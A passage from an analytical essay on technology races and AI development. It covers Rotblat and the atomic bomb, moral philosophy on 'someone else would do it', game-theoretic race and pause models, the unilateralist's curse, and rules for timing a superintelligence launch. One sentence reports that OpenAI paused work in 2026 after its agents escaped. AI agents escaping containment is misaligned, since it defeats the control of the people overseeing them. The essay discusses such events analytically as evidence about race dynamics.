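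Grace answers that self-interest will stop developers who understand the danger from building an AI that would probably kill them, since they have no more reason to build it than to build a useless machine. She admits that developers may be wrong about the danger, or may care more about a scientific triumph than about a share in the future. Her answer also gets weaker as the risk falls. A developer who believes that the risk is 5% and the rewards are enormous may be tempted even if he understands the danger.

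### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, began with a version of the first premise, which was that Germany would build one. The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat joined it from Britain for this reason. He told The Independent that he had worked on the bomb "precisely so that it should not be used", because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one.

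This was a reasonable argument in 1942, even for someone who doubted that Germany would succeed, because the third premise was so strong that the first could be fairly weak. If a German bomb would have done ten times as much harm as an American one, a chance of just over 10% that Germany would build it was enough to justify going ahead.

But the first premise turned out to be false. At Los Alamos, Rotblat saw that his reason for being there was hardly justified, though he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Towards the end of that year, Rotblat heard that the Germans had given up on a bomb long before. He decided that his presence "was no longer justified" (quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*)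 and resigned.

The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for moral reasons. Many of his colleagues stayed because they had come so far and wanted to see the end of it. Some hoped that the bomb would shorten the war with Japan. That may have been a good reason, but it was a new one. The project had started because of an argument about what a rival would do, and that argument didn't apply to Japan, which was nowhere near having a bomb of its own.

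The Soviet test of 1949 does not prove that someone would have built the bomb anyway, because Soviet scientists copied an American design that spies had given them. Someone would very likely have built a bomb eventually, but nobody knows how much later that would have been without the American one.

The United States did lead, as the second premise held, but no German competitor was close behind. The third premise also looks worse in hindsight. Rotblat had expected the Allies to use the bomb as a deterrent, not to drop it without warning on civilians. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago, including Leo Szilard, sent the Secretary of War a report that argued against a surprise attack on Japan. Two months later the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The people who had reasoned that "we" would use the bomb better than Hitler did not decide how to use it, though they may still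 have been right about Hitler. The third premise depends on who will control the technology once it exists, which may have little to do with who developed it or why.

### Does it excuse the person who does it?

Rotblat's resignation did not stop the bomb. If he had stayed, he could have said, probably truthfully, that his staying made no difference. Moral philosophers have long asked whether this is an excuse. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 essay, Glover (2003) considers a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says that someone else will take the job if he turns it down.

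Glover points out that a hired killer or an overseer of a gas chamber could also say that someone else would do the job. Hardly anyone would accept this excuse from them, yet it is difficult to refute for a consequentialist, who judges actions by their consequences. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same doesn't help, because a full description of what the scientist does has to include the fact that an equally qualified person would replace him. If everyone in exactly that position took the job, the result would be no worse. Leaving out such facts can lead to terrible decisions. For example, a state that ignored how its enemies would react might disarm alone and be destroyed.

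Glover thinks side effects give a stronger reason to refuse. A scientist who refuses is free to do useful research that the other applicants might not have chosen to do. His refusal may slightly change what his colleagues think of weapons work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job so that he can do it badly has to lie all the time, and may find it hard to stop lying elsewhere. But Glover concedes that side effects may favour taking the job if the scientist has a large family, no influence and no other prospects.

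Glover is much harsher on the claim that an action makes only a *small* difference. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's bowl. Nobody could notice the loss caused by any one bandit, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. With a dangerous technology, even a small share of the harm can be large. A developer who raises the risk of human extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point causes an expected 80,000 deaths among people now alive.

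Derek Parfit extended this kind of reasoning to cases in which an action makes no difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so each killer can say the victim would have died anyway. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does no harm by itself. On this view, if two companies would each have held back had the other done so, neither can excuse itself by saying the other was going ahead. A company whose rival would have gone ahead regardless has a better excuse.

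Bernard Williams raised a different objection in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). In his example, George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical weapons, is offered a job making them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work with more zeal. The case illustrates the third premise, and a utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooks the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves, as opposed to what they fail to prevent others from doing.

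Williams's objection is more persuasive when little depends on George's choice. If the zealous chemist really would cause thousands of extra deaths, it is hard to believe that George should allow them in order to avoid taking part himself. But George badly needs the salary, and people who stand to gain from believing a prediction about their rivals should check it more carefully than usual.

### What the AI companies said

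OpenAI began with almost exactly this argument. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and several others launched OpenAI as a non-profit that December. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic calls its position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

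Anthropic has also made a separate argument that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models. This requires a company to keep up with the leaders but not to overtake them.

The first premise was plausible on both occasions. Google had bought DeepMind, the leading laboratory in the field, in 2014, and by 2021 OpenAI itself was one of the competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects in 37 countries aimed at artificial general intelligence, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But very few of the 72 could have afforded to train a leading model, so the count is weak evidence of how soon others would have built the technology.

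The third premise is more doubtful, because it can't be true of everyone. OpenAI's founders thought they would be more responsible than Google, and Anthropic's founders thought they would be more responsible than OpenAI. At most one company can be the safest, and outsiders have no particular reason to trust a company's own opinion about which one that is.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition follows from the second and third premises. Unless a company is far enough ahead to keep its lead through a pause, pausing gives the lead to a rival it considers less careful.

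The old pledge, however, applied when Anthropic's own safeguards were inadequate, which is when the third premise is least likely to hold. In the example with risks of 5% and 10%, a company whose safeguards have failed may no longer be the developer with the 5% risk. Anthropic could reply that its poor safeguards are still better than a rival's. That may be true, but then the company's caution depends on its opinion of its competitors, and it will be least willing to pause when competition is closest. The heads of both companies called for slower development in September 2026, so they apparently believe that developers can still choose how fast AI advances, at least if the leading ones choose together.

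Some critics go further and say that warnings about AI helped create the companies. Grace notes that many people from the AI safety community have gone on to make AI more capable, and some now run companies that do so. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could kill everyone, had probably done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

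Altman's social-media post about a prominent critic is limited evidence about the history of the field, and he may have been teasing. But he was in a position to know why he started OpenAI, and his 2015 email fits the charge, since the fear that Google would get there first makes little sense unless it matters who does. Those who gave the warnings could reply that dramatic results in machine learning would have attracted the money and talent anyway. They may be right, but they should notice that this is the first premise again, which they don't usually accept from the companies.

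### Which country leads

Governments use the same argument about each other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead of China. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thought a "healthy lead" would let the country give up part of that lead to work on safety at the critical moment, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. He also feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent.

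How much this matters depends on how bad it would be for the rival to lead. Let *v* be the value of a future led by the rival, as a fraction of the value of one led by our own country. Suppose that letting the rival lead carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, while racing guarantees our lead but raises the risk to 25%, because everyone cuts corners. Racing is better if

0.75 > 0.9 × *v*, which means *v* < 83%.

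If racing gives us only a 60% chance of winning, *v* has to be below 75%. Someone who expects a permanent dictatorship might put *v* close to zero and accept a very dangerous race, while someone who thinks the two futures would be almost equally good should accept hardly any extra risk.

Grace leans towards the second view. She suggests that any humans with vast intelligence at their disposal would have a similar chance of creating something wonderful. Friends have replied that a more foolish government might use AI to lock in its present values before it had thought them through. She accepts that this complicates the question. Their reply shows that the disagreement is about whether a government with superintelligence would go on learning, not whether one country's values are better today.

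Rendall and colleagues think the fear of permanent totalitarian rule is reasonable, but point out that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. That would make the future with our own country in the lead worth less too, so *v* would rise. They also doubt that the lead would produce the safety Aschenbrenner wanted. For that, China would have to refrain from a preventive attack and then accept American terms. The American government would also have to care about safety, but the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and, in their view, has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

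They also question whether China is racing at all. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and at least in public, China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a race comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Many of them work in the technology industry, which has an interest in telling it.

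A government can keep secrets, so its public behaviour is limited evidence of what it is doing. The physicists of 1942 could not see that Germany was falling behind, and the war was their excuse for not finding out sooner. Grace observes that if the United States really would hold back were it not for China, then China is very well placed to propose that both slow down.

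## Several developers deciding separately

The argument for entering a race assumed that our entry wouldn't change how fast or how carefully the other developers work, but in practice they react. Even if every developer wants the technology to turn out well, their separate decisions can lead to a result that none of them would have chosen. Competition can push each of them to take risks it would rather avoid. And when many developers can each act alone, one who underestimates the danger is enough for the technology to be developed.

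### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.9, the winner's AI has a 90% chance of working and a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

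Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows every developer's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.3, and that level is its chance of success. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − enmity). With an enmity of 1, that payoff is zero, so the runner-up will overtake if it has any precautions left to cut. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, and it then wins with a 70% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 without being overtaken.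 In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, behave differently. Capabilities range from 0 to μ (mu), and a larger μ means that skill matters more than recklessness. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × enmity. But the team also takes the extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

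*s* = μ / (enmity × *n*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race with μ = 2.

| Chance of disaster when each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

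Adding three teams makes every case in the table more dangerous, and halving the enmity makes every case with any risk safer. More surprisingly, knowledge can increase the danger. Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities choose a moderate level of safety because they might be well ahead. A team has a reason to reduce safety if it knows that it is weak, or that it leads with a rival close behind.

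But adding teams can also lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With μ at 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. It can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, if capability matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, μ at 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 67% when teams know everyone's capability and 78% when they know only their own.

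The table does not justify AI companies hiding their progress from each other. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that public information is usually less risky than private information. States that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically reduce safety. The second effect dominates only in highly decisive races, where a small lead gives a much better chance of winning. In the 2013 model the smallest lead wins outright, so its finding that information can be dangerous seems to come from an extreme case. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which is how they hope to reduce enmity.

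Stafford, Trager and Dafoe conclude in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the team that is behind is not very capable, that team leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up. A team that is behind is dangerous when it is bitterly hostile to the leader and close enough to win by cutting corners.

Nobody knows the value of μ for AI, so the percentages in the 2013 model are not forecasts. In the model, a disaster is no worse than defeat by a hated rival. Most people think human extinction would be far worse, so one might hope that a terrible enough danger would make the racers stop.

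### Whether a worse catastrophe restrains anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In the paper's model, two players decide whether to be first to deploy a general AI. If the AI is safe, the first to deploy it gains nearly everything, and if it isn't, both players suffer the same catastrophe whoever deployed it.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Deploying first is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130, and letting the rival deploy is worth −0.2 × 1,000 = −200. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather be first than second. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the values are −1,930 and −2,000. Going first is still better by 70, because the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same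 whoever deploys.

Tan calls the range of cases in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example, a player prefers deploying to coming second if the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 262.5. Making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the upper limit to about 2,500 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a greater danger enlarges the region. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that does not attack can expect to survive, so more destructive weapons give it more reason to hold back.

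The problem gets worse if each developer believes it is more careful than its rivals. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. The advantage of going first rises from 70 to 170, or to 1,070 if the catastrophe is ten times worse. Tan calls this increase a "saviour premium". It makes the developers who fear catastrophe most the keenest to go first, as long as they also trust themselves more than their rivals.

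*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, two states each choose either to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause and take every precaution. A safe win is worth 1. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time if the two are equally capable, the winner takes all, and luck plays only a small part.

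Let *C* be the harm of a catastrophe, measured in safe wins. If both states pause, each has an expected value of 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses has an expected value of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 if *C* is above about 1.6. So if a catastrophe is at least twice as bad as a safe win is good, each state should pause if it expects the other to pause. If it expects the other to race, it should pause only if *C* is above about 8.9. When *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, both pausing and both racing are stable, and which one happens depends on whether the states trust each other to pause.

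These thresholds fall if losing is less terrible. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. They also depend on the relative strength of the two states. If the leader would win 88% of the time at equal levels of caution, then when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. The laggard's chance of winning then rises from 12% to 38%. A leader's caution can thus encourage a rival to race when it would otherwise have had little chance of winning.

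The word "moratorium" in the paper's subtitle is a little misleading, because a state that pauses in this model can still win. The two sides are agreeing to race slowly and safely. If a mutual pause meant that neither side ever got superintelligence, and each thought that outcome was as bad as losing, *C* would have to be above about 5.7, not 1.6, for the agreement to be worth keeping.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control as very harmful. They support this claim less well than their mathematical results, citing open letters, opinion polls and government measures from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized some of the letters and polls.

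### What the rival will do

Suppose that a state in the moratorium model is certain to lose if it pauses alone. If its rival races, the risk of catastrophe is then 15% whatever the state does, so *C* doesn't affect its choice and, as Tan concludes, no catastrophe is bad enough to make it pause. But each state would still pause if it expected the other to pause and *C* was above about 2.3. The two papers disagree mainly because Tan assumes that if a player waits, its rival will immediately deploy an equally dangerous AI. Tan defends this by saying that once a race is under way, the rival's acceleration is simply a fact. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters only to a developer that can influence its rival.

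In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that advance a technology until they choose to stop. The further the leading company goes, the greater the danger of a disaster that ends both companies' profits forever. A company that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. The danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it ends once both companies have stopped.

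A company whose rival has stopped will keep developing the technology if its profits would grow faster than the danger accumulates. If another year of development would raise its profits by 20%, it accepts a 10% chance of disaster in that year but not a 30% chance. Once the danger grows faster than profits, neither company wants to be the only one still developing. If each can see immediately when the other stops, each knows that the race will end if it stops, so both stop by that point. More danger makes them stop sooner, the opposite of Tan's result.

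However, the companies stop racing when it suits their shareholders, which could be far too late for everyone else. A company in this model would accept nearly a 20% annual risk of disaster for 20% more profit. In Jones's model, people who value their lives at much more than a year's consumption would refuse a 2% annual risk for 10% growth.

The result also depends on how quickly each company learns that the other has stopped. If a rival takes a long time to notice that a company has stopped, that company falls behind while the danger continues, so it may be better off racing. Even slow monitoring can be enough, though, when both sides know that racing is very likely to end in disaster. In the paper's numerical example, disaster strikes on average after one period of racing, and a race to the end can sustain itself only if news of a stop takes more than 15 periods to arrive. If the hazard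 is 40% lower, that threshold falls to 7 periods.

They may not know that about each other. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add the possibility that the rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. In the same example, with an average delay of two periods, both companies race to disaster if each thinks the chance that the other would ever stop is below about 9%. If the chance is above about 17%, it is worth it for a company to stop first and hope that its rival follows. Between these values, companies that agree on a common date can stop together, but they can also race to disaster.

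Faster monitoring can make such an agreement harder to keep. A company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to continue until it finds out, and if both do this, neither stops. If each company thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is sensible, a common stopping date works when the average delay in finding out is longer than about 2.3 periods and fails when it is shorter. Below about 0.6 periods, the companies do not need a common date because stopping first is safe enough.

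In AI, announcements are easy to see, but it is hard to tell whether a developer has actually stopped, because data centres are so difficult to inspect. The assumption that stopping ends the danger is also doubtful. It is more plausible for accidents during training than for misuse, since people can go on misusing a model long after its developer has stopped building new ones.

Better inspection would help, though perhaps least near the end of a race. Tan expects a leader to slow down if it can see that its rival is years behind, but a laggard that sees its rival about to finish might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan therefore also wants developers to share the prize. In the invented example, the players would wait as long as is best for them jointly only if the loser received about 49% of the prize. Another proposal is to make developers put up a deposit, which they lose if they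 deploy an AI without a safety certificate. To fully correct the incentive, the deposit would have to be twice one player's loss from the catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still discourage haste.

*The IAEA Solution* proposes that the laggard give up one dangerous technology in return for the leader sharing other discoveries. Rivals might keep to this trade without an enforcer because the laggard would have something to lose by cheating. For AI, the two sides would have to find discoveries that are valuable to the laggard but don't help it build the technology it gave up.

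Tan also predicts that smaller disasters would not slow a race, because the winner would still take everything. In 2026, OpenAI suspended some of its work after its agents escaped, which counts somewhat against this prediction. But the pauses were partial and the first lasted only two weeks, so they are weak evidence that a company would give up its lead.

### The unilateralist's curse

In the 2013 race model, teams with no enmity take full precautions because they don't care which team wins. Such developers could still cause a catastrophe by mistake, and the risk grows with their number. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

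Suppose that ten developers are each able to launch a project that would in fact do more harm than good. All of them want what is best for everyone. Each studies the question independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the project is good. The chance that a given developer holds back is 0.9, so the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

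1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If *N* developers each have an independent chance *p* of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. When *p* is 10%, this is 41% for five developers and 88% for twenty. The same formula applies to misuse, but here no developer intends harm.

When several developers decide separately, the most optimistic one determines whether the technology is developed. That developer's estimate of the technology's value is usually too high, even though the average of many independent estimates tends to be accurate. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. The buyer of an oil field is often the bidder who most overestimated how much oil it holds.

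The unilateralist's curse is worst for projects that are only moderately bad. In the paper's main example, people's errors in estimating a project's value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has a 16% chance of thinking the project good, and there is about a 50% chance that at least one of four people acting separately will launch it. If the true value is −3, the chance is only about 1% even with ten people. There is therefore less reason to worry about plans that almost any competent person would reject than about plans that divide experts.

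Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who in 1859 brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for hunting and "a touch of home". Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Rotblat's case is harder to judge. He realized in 1939 that uranium could sustain a chain reaction and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues, which, according to the paper, set off the British bomb project.

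Developers' errors are correlated, because they read the same papers, hire the same people and may share blind spots. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance of a mistake would be 10%, rather than the 65% for independent errors. But people who think a technology is too dangerous tend not to found companies to build it, so those in a position to act may be more optimistic than the average expert.

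One remedy is for developers to pool their evidence, which may show who has made the mistake. But they may not know who the others are, and well-informed people often still disagree after talking. Discussion can also be dangerous in itself. In one of the paper's imaginary cases, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. All but one want to keep it secret, and the one who disagrees mentions it at a conference.

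A developer can also correct for the curse on her own. If she is inclined to go ahead, she should ask what she would believe if she were the only one of the ten who felt that way, since that is when her decision matters most. Nine contrary opinions would be a good reason to think her estimate was too high. In the paper's example, someone who is the only person able to launch a project should do so if she estimates its value above 0. If two people could launch it, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. She doesn't need to communicate with the others, only to have a rough idea of how many could act. But this goes wrong if she mistakes silence for disagreement, since the other nine may never have thought of the project.

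The remaining remedy is for developers to defer to the group, even when they privately disagree. If the ten developers went ahead only when at least six were in favour, the chance of launching the harmful project would fall from 65% to about 0.015%. That figure assumes that their errors are independent, and a vote doesn't protect against a mistake they all share. It also assumes that a developer who loses the vote will respect it, which brings back the problem of incentives.

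Requiring everyone's agreement would be safer still, but it can block good projects. If the project is good and each of the ten has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one will veto it. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. With the same error rate, they would block 41% of good resolutions even if none of them ever acted out of national interest.

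A rule between these extremes does much better. If at least eight of the ten had to agree, and their errors were again independent, they would block about 7% of good projects and launch fewer than one in a million harmful ones. The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse. Someone who thinks a technology's benefits can wait but an existential catastrophe can't be undone should set it well above a simple majority.

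Any participant can also spoil a joint pause. If a pause would be good and each of ten developers has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it unnecessary, there is a 65% chance that at least one keeps building. A pause that needs every developer's voluntary cooperation is therefore fragile even if they all mean well. The saviour premium makes this worse, because the developer that most overrates its own safety has the strongest reason to continue.

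Critics reply that the world owes a lot to people who acted without permission. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. That history is a good reason not to apply the principle to ordinary inventions, which people can usually abandon if they turn out badly. It is a weaker reason where one mistake could be permanent, because if a lone optimist had destroyed civilization, nobody would be left to record it.

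### Calls for a joint slowdown

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, by Roussel and colleagues' count. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

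At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so", and report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. If both men meant what they said, their companies were in a position like the middle range of the moratorium model, where each side would pause if it could rely on the other to do the same. But they may not have meant it, since promising to pause carries no risk when nobody expects the condition to be met.

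Amodei returned to the subject on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. It also reported that Musk, who runs a competing AI company, wrote "Dario is right".

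Evaluators inside a company could tell its rivals whether it had really stopped, if they were free to report what they saw. Fudenberg and Koh's companies need that information. But having it does not commit anyone to stopping, and evaluators can report only on the companies that let them in.

Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need a slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models. He may have been right that companies can make these decisions individually. But if those who thought a slowdown was needed were right, one large company that disagreed could be enough to keep the race going.

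Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures might make accidents less likely, and an auditor could make companies more open with each other. But NDTV Profit noted that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Its reported terms concern how companies supervise themselves, not how fast they develop AI, so a company could sign it and race ahead without breaking any promise about speed.

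Governments could provide the enforcement that companies lack, but in late September President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. If the two leading countries must pause together, his opposition is enough to prevent a pause, whatever the companies want.

On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither country announced a limit on what it would build. A channel for incidents can stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and regular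 meetings may build some trust. But a government that hears about its rival's accidents still doesn't know whether the rival would stop development if it stopped first.

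## When to develop it, and what to develop first

Developers who trusted each other to pause would still have to decide when to start again. Many arguments against developing a dangerous technology are only arguments against developing it now. If safety research is steadily making the technology less dangerous, people have to decide how long to wait. They also have to decide whether to develop another technology first if it would protect them from the dangerous one.

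### The waiting rule

Waiting is also dangerous. Background risk is the risk that accumulates for as long as people go without a technology, and transition risk is the one-time risk they take when they introduce it.

Let *b* be the annual background risk and *P* the transition risk, and suppose that safety research reduces *P* at a proportional rate of *k* per year. If people wait *t* years, they get through both dangers with probability

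e⁻ᵇᵗ × (1 − *P*),

where *P* is the transition risk after *t* years. Each further year of waiting lowers the first factor by a proportion *b* and raises the second by a proportion *kP*/(1 − *P*). People should therefore wait as long as the gain exceeds the loss, and introduce the technology when

*kP*/(1 − *P*) = *b*.

Bostrom attributes a minimal model of this kind to Damon Binder, who published it in 2021.

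Suppose the transition risk *P* is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, and the background risk is 0.5% a year. Under the rule, the developer waits until *P* has fallen to about 4.8%, which takes about 14 years.

| Years of waiting | Chance of surviving the wait | Transition risk by then | Chance of getting through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 12.1% | 85.7% |
| 14 | 93.2% | 4.9% | 88.6% |
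| 30 | 86.1% | 1.0% | 85.2% |
| 50 | 77.9% | 0.1% | 77.8% |

Waiting 30 years is better than going ahead at once, but waiting 50 years is worse, even though the technology is almost perfectly safe by then.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as background risk. On the impersonal view, it is the annual chance that something else causes an existential catastrophe. On the person-affecting view, if the technology would stop people dying of old age, it is closer to a given person's chance of dying this year, which is about 2.5% if people have 40 years left on average. With *b* at 2.5%, the two sides of the rule are equal at the start, so people should introduce the technology at once. Two people who agree on everything about the technology can therefore disagree by 14 years about when to introduce it, because they hold different views of background risk.

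If the existential background risk is only 0.01% a year, the rule gives a wait of about 53 years. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* argues that one percentage point of safety would be worth a delay of over ten million years, but that is the longest delay worth accepting for that gain. If research removes nearly all of the risk within a century, there is no reason to wait longer than that.

The rule counts only survival, so it gives no weight to the benefits people miss while they wait. It also assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk for good. If a launch removed only half of that risk, there would be less reason to hurry, and a more general formula in Bostrom's appendix would give a wait of about 21 years instead of 14. Finally, the rule assumes that nobody else will introduce the technology in the meantime. If a rival will launch in five years, a developer doesn't have the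 option of a 14-year wait.

The assumption that *k* is constant is probably the least realistic. Transition risk falls only if someone does research that works, and that research may be much more productive at some stages than at others.

### Bostrom's timing results

Bostrom's 2026 paper applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, using the person-affecting view. Its basic timing model uses the same lifespans as his go/no-go model, 40 and 1,400 years. The table uses his formula to show how long people should wait to maximize their life expectancy.

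| Annual fall in AI risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 14 years |
| 5% | launch now | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 90% a year, researchers finish most of the work within two years. If it falls by 1% a year, people die faster than the AI gets safer, so waiting is worthwhile only when the initial risk is extremely high. The longest waits are justified when progress is between these extremes. News that safety research is going badly can therefore be a reason to wait longer or to stop waiting, depending on how badly it is going.

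Bostrom found a similar reversal when he allowed for impatience. If superintelligence only lengthens life, people who care less about the distant future should launch later, because the extra centuries are worth less to them. But if it also makes life much better, they should launch sooner, because they don't want to wait for the improvement.

These results rest on the same assumptions as his go/no-go threshold, including the choice to count only people who already exist. But the main pattern, that the best wait is longest at intermediate rates of progress, doesn't depend on that choice. In the earlier example, with a 20% transition risk and a 0.5% background risk, the best wait is zero if *k* is 2%, about 16 years if *k* is 5%, and six years if *k* is 50%.

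### A short pause near the end

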